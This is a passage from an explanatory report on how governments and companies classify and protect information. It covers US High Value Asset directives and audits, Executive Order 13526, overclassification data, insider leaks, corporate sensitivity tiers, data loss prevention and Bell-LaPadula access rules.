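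The rule makes sense because an intruder who gets in through the rota may be able to reach the sensor readings, which share its logins and network. Protecting the rota less than the readings could therefore leave the readings exposed. Engineers can avoid the expense by moving the rota to a separate system. This works well for a rota but less well for information that staff need to use alongside the readings.

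Swanson and colleagues avoid some of the waste by matching backups to the availability rating alone. Investigative files rated high for confidentiality and moderate for availability make a high-impact system, but in their examples the agency would copy the files over a network to a partly equipped or bare second site. They reserve mirrored systems and a fully equipped, ready site for systems rated high for availability. The overall security controls can still require more than continuity does. For example, Swanson and colleagues note that a system with no role in the government's emergency functions doesn't need an alternate site for its recovery plan, but its security controls may require one.

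The scale also stops at high, so a system whose loss would harm a hundred people can get the same rating as one whose loss would harm several million. An agency with forty high-impact systems therefore can't use the ratings to decide which to fix first.

### High Value Assets

In 2015, intruders stole personal records from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal recruitment and staffing. Federal Times (2015) reported that the government first put the number of people affected at more than 4 million and later raised it to 21.5 million. In response, Tony Scott, then the federal chief information officer, began a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint" on 12 June. He had agencies fix urgent weaknesses, tighten logins and identify their most valuable systems, which officials called High Value Assets. OMB reported that use of strong authentication, which requires more than a password,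 rose from 42% to 72% across civilian agencies during the sprint.

By then, agencies had been rating their systems under FIPS 199 for a decade. OMB now also had them consider what an adversary would want, along with its abilities, intentions and known targets. OMB's working definition covered assets "of particular interest to potential adversaries" and collections of data that stood out for their size or content. This definition suits a personnel database, because one employee's record has modest value to a foreign intelligence service, while millions together would let the service look for people with debts, relatives abroad or sensitive jobs.

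OMB's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (2018) replaced the single definition with three categories, and an asset can qualify under any of them.

- Informational value: the information, or the system that handles it, is of high value to the government or its adversaries.
- Mission essential: the agency can't carry out its primary essential functions within the expected time without the asset.
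- Federal civilian enterprise essential: the asset serves a critical function in keeping civilian government as a whole secure and resilient.

The first category is close to sensitivity. The second is close to MITRE's crown jewel, with a time limit like the tolerable downtime. The third covers assets that other agencies rely on, which an agency could easily leave off the list if it considered only its own mission. Agencies designate most assets, but OMB and the Department of Homeland Security can add assets themselves. Like FIPS 199, the programme excludes national security systems.

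Designating an asset creates obligations for the agency. CISA, the part of Homeland Security that oversees civilian agencies' computer security, issued a binding order, *BOD 18-02*, that requires each agency to review its list every quarter. If the government selects an asset for assessment, the agency can't restrict the timing or scope of the tests. It then has 30 days to fix major or critical weaknesses, or to submit a plan for fixing them within a year and report progress monthly. If an agency decides not to fix a weakness, it has to explain why in a letter, which OMB requires the head of the agency to sign.

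*Security Weaknesses in the Department's Mission-Critical High Value IT Assets* (2023), an audit by the Department of Commerce's inspector general, found that the department had 65 high value assets and had carried out the required tests, but had not fixed every weakness on time. Testers had attempted break-ins on 28 assets. CISA led seven of these tests, and staff fixed the resulting weaknesses on time. The department led the other 21, and 17 of those systems had at least one overdue weakness. The auditors counted 58 overdue weaknesses, which were late by nearly six months on average.

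The contrast suggests that agencies move faster when an outside body is watching. The evidence is limited, because it covers only seven systems and the department's deadlines were different, in some cases shorter.

Staff were also slow to fix weaknesses that attackers were known to be using elsewhere. Commerce OIG found at least one overdue fix on 30 of the 63 assets it could check. The average delay was 270 days, although a single bureau accounted for about 92% of the backlog. The auditors then attacked seven of the assets and found an exploitable weakness in every one. One weakness could have given an intruder control of 135 components in the same system.

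Staff attributed the delays to a shortage of time and money and to dependencies between systems. The auditors said these reasons are common to all kinds of information systems. The High Value Asset label should have given these systems priority, but apparently it didn't.

The records were unreliable too. SC Magazine reported that over half of the Commerce systems in another audit were missing entries in fields such as High Value Asset status, and that two with a blank status were listed as High Value Assets elsewhere in the department. A later Commerce OIG audit, *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management*, concluded that the department "cannot secure unseen and untracked assets". All this evidence comes from one department, and others may do better or worse.

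### Which rules still apply

The 2018 OMB memorandum M-19-03 cancelled the 2015 plan and a 2016 memorandum, M-17-09, that had defined High Value Assets. M-19-03 still appears to be in force in October 2026. OMB withdrew two cybersecurity memoranda in January 2026, but Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) identifies them as M-22-18 and M-23-16, which concerned assurances from software suppliers.

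BOD 18-02, which replaced CISA's *BOD 16-01*, the first directive on High Value Assets, also appears to be current. It is a standing order from 2018, so it was not among the orders covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*, which were emergency directives issued between 2019 and 2024. The only evidence that both documents are still in force is that no withdrawal has come to light, which is weaker than a recent confirmation.

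The auditors measured Commerce against a two-week limit for fixing weaknesses that attackers already exploit, which came from a 2021 directive, BOD 22-01. CISA (2026) replaced that approach on 10 June 2026 with BOD 26-04, under which agencies fix high-risk weaknesses quickly and defer the rest. According to ExecutiveGov, urgency now depends on whether the asset is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the weakness, whether they could automate the attack completely, and how much control they would gain. These factors cover the ease or effect of a break-in but not how much the agency needs the asset, so the High Value Asset list still serves a separate purpose.

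### Guesses, incentives and other people's losses

The wholesaler's figures came from three managers' opinions, so they are less precise than they look. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that valuation can be subjective, but argue that consistency usually matters more than exact figures, because leaders can still see which losses are worse and correct the numbers in later rounds.

The argument holds for rankings, because the order of the list stays the same if managers overestimate every loss by the same factor. But the error does affect targets. If the wholesaler's true losses are double the estimates, the total reaches $300,000 at hour 13 instead of hour 16, the technicians have nine hours instead of 12, and the standby server that looked adequate is an hour too slow. Later rounds will correct the error only if the company has outages to learn from, so it may never discover errors in its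 estimates of rare and severe losses, which matter most.

Quinn and colleagues recommend simulating a range of losses instead of using a single figure. The simulation would at least show the directors that the limit might fall anywhere between, say, hour 13 and hour 20. They could then choose a faster option to be safe, or knowingly accept the risk.

People who estimate the value of their own systems also have reasons to misstate it. A manager whose system ranks high can expect it to be restored sooner and has a stronger case for funding, so exaggeration would be unsurprising. The clearest documented case, however, involves possible understatement. Commerce OIG found that the US Patent and Trademark Office had asked the department to remove the High Value Asset label from all of its systems, and that the department's chief information officer agreed for most of them in September 2023. The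 request may have been justified, since an agency can list too many systems as easily as too few. But the office also had an incentive to make it, because the label brings intrusive tests and monthly reports but no automatic funding.

Whether owners score a loss too high or too low therefore depends on what a high score brings. A company that gives larger budgets for higher BIA scores should expect owners to inflate them, while a regulator that inspects high-scoring systems should expect owners to understate them. Some existing procedures counter both biases. Homeland Security meets with agencies each year to validate their lists, and in Quinn and colleagues' method, leaders set the criteria before owners fill in the scores. Even so, the owner usually knows the system better than the person checking.

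Harm to outsiders is harder to correct for, because the people scoring the loss don't bear it. Quinn and colleagues' three headings cover the organisation's own mission, finances and reputation, so a customer's loss counts only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost sale for the company.

Suppose the medicines wholesaler also holds prescription records for 200,000 patients, and expects a leak to cost it $1 million in penalties and legal fees. If the leak would also do $20 of harm to each patient on average, in wasted time, fraud or embarrassment, the patients lose $4 million that doesn't appear in the register. The company will protect the records as if a leak would do $1 million of damage, when the total is $5 million. Quinn and colleagues describe their headings as illustrative and leave each organisation to choose its own, so the wholesaler could add one for harm to patients, but it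 has no financial reason to do so unless a regulator or a customer insists.

FIPS 199 is better in this respect because it requires agencies to count harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. If someone steals a personnel agency's records, the harm to the people in those records counts fully towards the rating, even if the agency can go on hiring. The highest rating is high, so harm beyond that level doesn't raise the rating further.

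## How do governments classify information, and how well does it work?

US agencies classify secrets separately from the FIPS 199 scheme, grading them only by the harm that disclosure would do to the country. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules that agencies follow today. Because this test comes from a president's order rather than an act of Congress, any president can rewrite it.

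The order was still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), which ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, published in August, cites the order as the source of the rules. National Security Council staff began an overhaul in June 2022, but it led to no new policy during 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Donald Trump signed a related directive in June 2026, but it deals with the computer systems that hold secrets. It re-established the committee responsible for those systems and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) their national manager, according to Edwards's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

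### What officials may classify

Officials can classify information under the order only if four conditions hold:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, produced it or had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information concerns one of eight subjects, which include military plans and weapons, intelligence, foreign relations, scientific or economic matters that bear on national security, and weaknesses in systems or installations.
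- The official can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The ownership condition leaves most private work outside the order. Officials can use the order to classify an aircraft company's radar drawings if the Air Force pays for the design, but not if the company pays for it. The order therefore suits defence contractors better than companies doing their own AI research. A contractor's engineer can't originally classify anything, but if she writes something she thinks should be secret, she has to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

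The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order gives no scale for telling serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, but officials who hesitate between two levels must choose the lower. If they seriously doubt whether to classify something at all, they must leave it unclassified.

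Officials must be able to describe the damage from disclosure, which should discourage them from classifying out of habit. But the document itself needs only a short reason that cites one of the eight subjects. A reader who doubts a Secret stamp may therefore find a reference to military plans and nothing about the harm disclosure would cause. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and imagery, went further by adding a note on the likely damage from disclosure when it merged its classification instructions into one guide. ISOO praised the merged guide as a best practice in its *2017 Report to the President*.

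Officials can't classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition. They also can't classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security.

### One document from creation to release

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. In 2024, agencies reported just 1,661 people who could make this decision, of whom 694 could classify up to Top Secret and only four were limited to Confidential. Everyone else with a clearance does derivative classification, which means marking new material at the level of the classified material it draws on. They copy the marking from their source or look it up in a classification guide, where officials with original authority list the elements of a subject and the level of each.

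Suppose the Navy develops a buoy that listens for submarines. In March 2026 an admiral with original authority signs this guide.

| Element | Level | Declassify on |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy is buying the buoy | Unclassified | |
| Number of buoys sent to one named port | Unclassified | |
| Numbers sent to all ports, listed together | Confidential | 1 March 2036 |
| Distance at which the buoy detects a submarine | Secret | 1 March 2036 |

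The third line applies the rule on compilations. Each delivery is public, and a dock worker could count the crates, but a list of all the deliveries would show where the Navy expects to find submarines. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that would itself qualify for classification.

In June 2026 an analyst writes a budget paper. Her first paragraph gives the number of buoys the Navy wants, the second gives the detection distance, and the third draws on an intelligence report that another agency marked Confidential until June 2041. She marks the paragraphs Unclassified, Secret and Confidential, in that order. The whole paper takes the highest level, Secret, and the latest declassification date, June 2041. She adds her name and a list of her sources.

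The high-water mark applies to the declassification date as well as the classification level. Under the admiral's guide, the detection distance is declassified in 2036, but a reader who goes by the date on the analyst's paper will keep it secret for another five years. The analyst could have avoided this by moving the classified paragraphs to a separate annex, which the order calls for whenever practicable.

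If a sailor posts the detection distance online in 2029, the leak doesn't declassify it. The analyst's colleagues can challenge the marking if they think it's wrong, and the agency must give them an impartial review without punishing them for asking. Members of the public can also request a review of a particular document. Either kind of dispute can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of experts and senior officials.

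An official who makes an original classification decision normally sets a declassification date within ten years, or within 25 if the information is sensitive enough. In 2017, 66% of original decisions were for ten years or less. The buoy paper becomes unclassified in June 2041 unless an official with original authority extends the secrecy, to at most 25 years after the paper was written. To keep it secret longer, the Navy needs an exemption on a listed ground, such as that release would impair the use of advanced technology in an American weapon. Exempt records are declassified after 50 years, except in extraordinary cases or when they would reveal informants or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Those exceptions end after 75 years, which for the buoy paper means the end of 2101, unless the appeals panel approves a further exemption. Obama's order bans indefinite classification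 but sets no final date by which every secret must end.

### Clearance, need to know and compartments

To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. An agency grants the clearance if it finds the person trustworthy enough for that level of classification. Whoever holds the document judges whether the person needs it for an official task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on tanks therefore has no right to read a Confidential paper about buoys.

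The need-to-know rule relies on busy colleagues' judgement, so agencies add compartments for their most sensitive material. A compartment is a group of secrets that only named people may see, whatever clearance others hold. Intelligence agencies use compartments to protect sources and methods, and the Pentagon runs special access programmes for some weapons. Officials may set up a special access programme only if the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules aren't enough.

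The Navy might put the buoy's detection distance in a compartment if it had measured the distance by testing the buoy against a foreign submarine without the crew's knowledge. The analyst would then need to be on the compartment's access list, as well as hold a Secret clearance, to see the figure. If the information leaked, investigators could also use the list to narrow their search to a small number of people.

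People in separate compartments can't see each other's material, so they can't notice what it means in combination. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that American agencies had held pieces of information about the attackers without putting them together, and it blamed a system that rewarded guarding information more than sharing it. Agencies widened access in response. The Commission's criticism also applies to ordinary need-to-know rules, but formal compartments separate people more strictly.

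### Secret from the moment it exists

The largest exception to classification by executive order is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress passed to control nuclear knowledge. The act defines as Restricted Data all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The data stay restricted until the government declassifies them or removes them from the category. Nobody has to decide that a particular fact would do damage. A physicist who works out a new way to trigger an atomic bomb creates Restricted Data even if she has never worked for the government.

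Lawyers call such information "born secret". It is secret from the start, so there is no period before a classification decision when a scientist could publish or talk about it. The executive order requires an official to justify secrecy and set a date for it to end, whereas the act keeps the data secret until the government determines that it can publish them without undue risk, and sets no deadline for that review.

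In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after other people reached similar conclusions and published them, so no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

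Supporters of this approach can point out that the subject is unusually narrow, that a working scientist can usually recognise it, and that a mistake could lead to the destruction of a city. These reasons get weaker as the subject gets broader. Nuclear weapons also require materials that are hard to obtain, so a leaked weapon design isn't enough to build a bomb.

### Sensitive but unclassified

Agencies also hold much information that doesn't meet the damage test but still needs care, such as tax files, police records and companies' trade secrets. Each agency used to have its own labels for it. Obama replaced them in 2010 with a single category, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). It covers unclassified information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or holds, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard or restrict it. To decide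 whether information is CUI, an official therefore looks for such a rule instead of estimating damage. Agencies must keep CUI on systems rated at least moderate for confidentiality on the FIPS 199 scale.

Adoption has been slow. Agencies were supposed to issue their policies by the end of 2020. By late 2024, half of the 82 departments and agencies that ISOO tracked had finished, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had given a target date of 31 December 2029. ISOO blamed the pandemic and the overhaul that began in 2022, which led many agencies to wait for new rules.

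Contractors also often find it hard to tell what counts as CUI, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance*, and the requirements differ between agencies and programmes. Under an ISOO notice of 2 September 2026, agencies must specify which of the material they supply is CUI in every contract that requires access to it.

CUI has no levels, so the same label covers very different harms, and officials are tempted to use such a broad label for other purposes. In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for power to withhold some CUI from people who request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The military would have to judge that the risk to national security outweighed the public interest, but a label designed to standardise handling would become a reason for secrecy. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified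 records from public-access laws* warned that the proposal could affect a wide range of defence records. Adam Marshall of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press said in Common Dreams' *Congress Urged to Reject Pentagon Effort to 'Hide Unclassified Information'* that the category was already too broad to serve as an exemption.

### Britain's three levels

In April 2014, the United Kingdom's Cabinet Office replaced six classification markings (Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) with three (Official, Secret and Top Secret). It told departments not to translate old markings into new ones mechanically.

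In the British scheme, Official covers most of the government's work, including the routine material that used to be Unclassified. Staff don't have to mark Official material, but they add "Sensitive" to the part that could do more harm if it leaked. All government information therefore needs some protection under the scheme.

The Cabinet Office tied each level to a type of attacker as well as an amount of harm. Departments protect Official information against roughly the threats that a large private company faces, Secret information against determined and highly capable attackers, and Top Secret information against the most serious threats. RAND's security levels for AI developers work in a similar way. Linking each level to an attacker makes it easier to decide which controls it needs, whereas the American standard of "serious damage" doesn't identify who might want the information.

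The United States has moved part of the way towards fewer levels. In 2017 ISOO described the American system as two levels in practice, because agencies already used only two standards each for clearances, computer systems and physical protection. Confidential accounted for about 15% of original classification decisions that year. ISOO suggested that the country might move to two levels and called the British change successful, though it gave no figures. Fewer levels should mean fewer wrong choices between neighbouring ones, but they also make each mistake larger, since a British official who finds Official too weak must jump to Secret, with its separate computers and stricter vetting.

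### How much the United States classifies

ISOO published yearly totals of classification decisions until 2017. The table draws on ISOO's *Report to the President* for 2001 and 2004 and its 2017 report. It also draws on Price's (2015) summary, *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*, and a National Archives press release summarizing 2016. The years are US fiscal years, which end in September.

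| Year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 260,678 | 32.8 million | 126 |
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15.3 million | 44 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77.5 million | 1,656 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million | 1,407 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49.4 million | 845 |

The counts of original decisions are the more reliable figures, because few people make these decisions and agencies track them closely. The number of original decisions fell by more than four-fifths between 2004 and 2017, and the number of people authorized to make them fell from 4,132 in 2001 to 1,661 in 2024. Defenders of the system can fairly cite these declines as evidence of restraint, although one broad original decision can require millions of derivative markings.

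The totals for derivative classification are much less reliable. Agencies estimate them by sampling, and ISOO acknowledged in one of its reports that the data were hard to capture and analyse accurately. Much of what the totals count is also repetition. ISOO inspected one agency that claimed to have created hundreds of classified documents and found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many separate secrets exist.

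No government-wide count has appeared since 2017. Lauren Harper writes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped publishing one because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent. Congress and the White House therefore can't tell whether secrecy is growing.

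Protecting classified information cost the US government and industry $9.85 billion in 2008, according to Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) figures reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2009). In 2017 the government spent $18.39 billion and its contractors $1.49 billion, so the total doubled in nine years, before adjusting for inflation. More recent figures vary too much to extend the series. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO couldn't tell whether spending had fallen that much or the agencies had changed their accounting.

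### How much of it needs to be secret?

Officials who run the classification system agree that too much is classified. In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described a deep-seated culture of secrecy in the executive branch and recommended a law allowing classification only where there was a demonstrable need. Congress largely ignored the recommendation. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information didn't need to be classified. Her figure was an impression rather than an estimate from a sample, but she had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

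The Pentagon made the same complaint in a memo of 5 October 2026, in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems". According to Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, he ordered a trial of AI tools that would become the single reference for original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. In August the Air Force had told potential suppliers that officials relied on outdated programs, with high error rates and frequent overclassification. Neither statement is a measurement, and a department that wants to replace its tools has a reason to stress their faults.

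Inspections provide firmer numbers, though mostly on errors in how documents are marked. ISOO checked 161 documents at five agencies in 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common was a missing list of sources, and others included wrong dates and names. Such errors make it hard to trace why a document is secret, but they don't show that it should be public. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, so the sample may not represent the agencies that produce the most secrets.

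The guides are a more serious problem, because derivative classifiers copy whatever is in them. Only one of the nine guides ISOO examined met every requirement. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left the decision to the reader. One agency's guide complied with the rules, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or had heard of it.

Obama had tried to fix the guides by ordering agencies to review all of them periodically. The Federation of American Scientists called this potentially one of the order's most significant features, because the guides are the system's detailed operating instructions. In the 2017 review, agencies examined 2,865 guides, cancelled 221 and merged 533. This removed a good deal of duplication, but the totals don't show how much information the agencies declassified, because everything in a cancelled guide can remain classified under another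 one.

Inspectors general have reported more favourable findings. After Congress passed a law against overclassification in 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that the department showed no sign of widespread misclassification, although officials misunderstood parts of the process. The audit covered only that department, and auditors mainly checked whether staff had followed the rules. An audit of this kind will pass a document that follows its classification guide, even if the guide is too cautious.

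ISOO found this problem in declassification. Reviewers examined 83.8 million pages in 2017 and released 55% of them. Agencies scored well when ISOO assessed how they applied their guidance, so ISOO concluded that the guidance itself was probably too risk-averse.

There seems to be no published trial in which several US government officials independently marked the same documents to test how consistently they classify information. The nearest evidence comes from disputes between agencies. Harper says it isn't unusual for the State Department to approve a document for release and for the CIA to insist that it stay secret. The two agencies may be protecting different things, so some disagreement is legitimate, but the order's vague wording also lets each agency be right under its own reading.

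In 2017, cleared staff made 721 formal challenges to markings, and agencies upheld the existing classification in 88% of them. But the appeals panel upheld agencies in full only 7% of the time that year, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The panel released 58% of the documents in full and 35% in part.

Both rates come from unusual samples. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the 721 challenges and the six largest intelligence agencies for only three, and most agencies were judging their own work. The panel hears only from requesters who chose to appeal, often about old documents that may have been correctly classified when they were first marked. Its 7% rate is good evidence that agencies keep contested information secret too long, but weak evidence about the millions of documents that nobody requests. The panel is also slow.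 It had 1,217 appeals waiting in 2018 and still had more than 1,200 in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

Defenders of caution argue that wrongly withholding a memo may only delay a historian, while wrongly releasing one may expose an informant to arrest or execution. Reviewers often can't tell which memo is dangerous, because a detail that seems harmless may reveal a secret when a foreign intelligence service combines it with what it already knows. This reasoning is sound for a single document.

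Classification works less well for millions of documents, because the small harms of overclassification add up and fall almost entirely on people other than those who mark the pages. Overclassification slows the sharing of warnings, and ISOO counts it among the barriers to protecting information properly. Harper proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and paying staff whose challenges succeed. She would also make agencies spend the equivalent of 10% of their classification costs on declassification. These measures would give officials a reason to classify less, though someone would have to measure overclassification before imposing fines.

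### Leaks by people with clearance

Three of the best-known leaks of this century came from people the US government had cleared to handle secrets. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists files on the agency's surveillance programmes. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted intelligence on the war in Ukraine and other subjects on Discord, a chat service.

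In all three cases, the documents carried the right sort of labels and the leakers knew what the labels meant, but access was too loosely controlled. The cables Manning leaked were on a network that agencies had opened widely after the September 11 attacks so that staff could share information, and she could download far more than her work required. Snowden and Teixeira maintained computer systems, a job that can give people access to files they have no need to read.

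Obama responded to Manning's leak in 2011 with another executive order, on the security of classified networks, which led agencies to set up programmes to spot disloyal or careless insiders, but Snowden and Teixeira still leaked. The Air Force's inspector general reported in 2023 that people in Teixeira's unit had noticed him looking at intelligence outside his job and had failed to report it properly, so a monitoring system would have helped only if somebody had acted on its findings.

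Officials can reply that leakers are a tiny fraction of the people with access. More than four million Americans were eligible to see classified information in 2019, and very few of them are known to have passed it to the press or a foreign state. Leaks to newspapers become public straight away, but a spy who quietly copies files may go unnoticed for decades, so the known cases are a minimum.

The number of people with clearances depends partly on how much agencies classify. If agencies mark routine logistics papers Secret, clerks and drivers need clearances to do their work, and each of them becomes another person who could leak something that matters. Classifying less would let agencies clear fewer people and watch them more closely.

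## How do companies classify information and enforce the labels?

Most large companies sort information into three or four tiers by how much its disclosure would harm the company, whereas governments consider harm to the nation. The names vary, but Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted are common. A company that makes batteries for electric bicycles might use them as shown below, with descriptions of harm that follow an example in ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard on information security.

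| Tier | Harm from disclosure | Example | Typical handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | Product brochure | Anyone may share it |
| Internal | Minor embarrassment or inconvenience | Staff handbook | Employees only |
| Confidential | Significant short-term damage to the business | Next season's prices | Named teams, encrypted if sent outside |
| Restricted | Serious long-term damage, or a threat to the company's survival | Electrolyte formula | Named people, on approved systems only |

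A company with three tiers often merges the top two. Its staff then face fewer borderline choices, but they have to give the formula and next season's prices the same protection. That could mean stricter handling of the prices, but more likely the formula will be handled too loosely.

Outside auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives advice on meeting its requirements. Under the 2022 editions, the battery maker would list its information and the systems that hold it, and name an owner for each entry. The owner of the formula, perhaps the head of research, would choose its tier by considering confidentiality, integrity, availability and the demands of customers, regulators and other outsiders. Staff would then label the formula wherever it appears, in a page header, a watermark or the file's metadata (information about a file that travels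 with it). Metadata matters most for enforcement because software can read it reliably.

A certificate is limited evidence that a company has classified its information well. The company designs its own tiers and can leave out any of the standard's listed controls if it justifies the omission in writing. An auditor can check that a labelling procedure exists and that staff follow it, but cannot tell whether the formula belongs in a higher tier. Labels also show a thief which files are worth taking, as ISO/IEC 27002 acknowledges.

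### Reasonable measures

Companies have a legal reason to classify information, because a company that doesn't try to keep a secret can lose the right to protect it. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if it isn't generally known or easy to work out, has economic value because it is secret, and has an owner who has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A 2016 European Union directive sets a similar test. Unlike a patent, which expires, a trade secret lasts as long as it meets these conditions.

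Neither law lists the measures a company has to take, so courts decide case by case. In 1983 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against Electro-Craft, a maker of electric motors whose former employees had started a rival firm. Electro-Craft hadn't marked its technical documents as confidential and had sent drawings to customers and suppliers without a confidentiality warning. The court concluded that the company had never made clear to its staff what it considered secret.

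Courts don't expect perfect security, however. Rockwell, which made printing presses, kept its engineering drawings in a vault but let suppliers hold copies. A trial judge threw out its claim against a competitor that had obtained some of the drawings. A federal appeals court revived the claim in 1991. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that every extra precaution costs money and slows work, so a jury should normally decide whether the owner weighed those costs sensibly against the added security.

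A labelling scheme gives employees notice of what is secret and shows a court that the company spent more effort on its most valuable information. But if staff label carelessly, a defendant can use the mistakes to argue that nobody took the scheme seriously.

### From written policy to enforced rules

The weakest form of enforcement is a written policy. Employees take a training course and sign an agreement not to send Confidential files outside the company. The agreement gives the company grounds to dismiss or sue anyone who breaks it, but does not block them from sending the files.

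Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks files as they leave the company, for example by email, web upload or memory stick, and can block the transfer or alert the security team. It can recognise secret material by reading the label in the metadata, looking for telltale words or number patterns, or comparing the file with stored fingerprints of known secret documents. Copying the text into a new file usually removes the label. A fingerprint built from many short passages can still match the copied text, but the software will miss a screenshot or a paraphrase unless it can also read images or recognise meaning.

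Access control acts earlier, when someone tries to open the file. Role-based control grants access by job, so every battery chemist can open the formula and nobody in sales can. Attribute-based control applies a rule that combines several facts. The battery maker might let people open the formula only if they are assigned to the electrolyte project, are using a company laptop and are in a country where the company has an office. This is more precise, but someone has to keep all those facts up to date. Neither kind of control limits what an authorised reader does with the contents afterwards.

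Mandatory access control covers that gap. In ordinary systems, the person who creates a file can share it with anyone. Under mandatory control, the operating system enforces limits that neither the file's creator nor its readers can change. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at MITRE, set out the best-known rules in 1973 for US Air Force computers that held secrets at several levels. The two main rules are:

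- No read up: a person can't read anything above their own level.
- No write down: a person can't write anything to a level below the one they are working at.

Suppose Priya, a chemist at the battery maker, is cleared for Restricted information, and Tom, a salesman, is cleared only for Internal. The first rule stops Tom from opening the formula. The second stops Priya from saving anything into the Internal folder that Tom uses while she is logged in at Restricted level. To write Tom a note about the office party, she has to log in at Internal level, and in that session she can't open the formula.

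The second rule exists because the company trusts Priya but can't trust every program she runs. If she installs a calendar app that secretly contains malicious code, the code runs with her permissions and can read the formula. Without the second rule, it could copy the formula into Tom's folder, and Tom could read it without breaking the first rule.

The rules also handle compartments. Each level then has two parts, a grade and a set of compartments, and one level *dominates* another if its grade is at least as high and its set includes all the other's compartments:

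(g₁, C₁) dominates (g₂, C₂) if g₁ ≥ g₂ and C₂ ⊆ C₁

A person can read a file if their level dominates the file's, and can write to it if the file's level dominates theirs. If Priya's level is Restricted with the compartment {formula}, she can't read a Restricted file marked {formula, suppliers}, because her level doesn't include the suppliers compartment.

The rules are awkward to apply strictly. Information can move up but not down, so a harmless paragraph that Priya writes during a Restricted session stays Restricted until someone with special authority lowers its level. Each person with that authority could also leak. The rules also let Tom write into a Restricted file he can't read. This keeps the file secret but lets him damage it, so systems often forbid it. And no operating system can stop Priya from photographing her screen. Mandatory control is therefore common in military systems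 but rare in ordinary offices, although the tools are widely available. For example, SELinux, a Linux security module that the NSA released in 2000, can enforce both rules.

### How accurate are the labels?

All this software depends on a person or program having labelled the file correctly. There is little independent research on how often company files are labelled correctly. Most public figures on unlabelled company data come from firms that sell labelling tools, and these firms mainly examine organisations that already suspect they have a problem. The better studies use government or leaked documents.

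In a 2020 study, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, asked people to find sensitive information in real government documents, sometimes without help and sometimes with a prediction from a simulated classifier. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on sensitive and non-sensitive documents, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Predictions from a perfect classifier raised the reviewers' score by 60%. Since the maximum is 1, their unaided score was at most about 0.63. Even predictions from a mediocre classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 0.7, raised their score by 38% and their speed by 72%. Company staff may do better, because labelling a memo they have just written is easier than finding sensitive information in other people's records.

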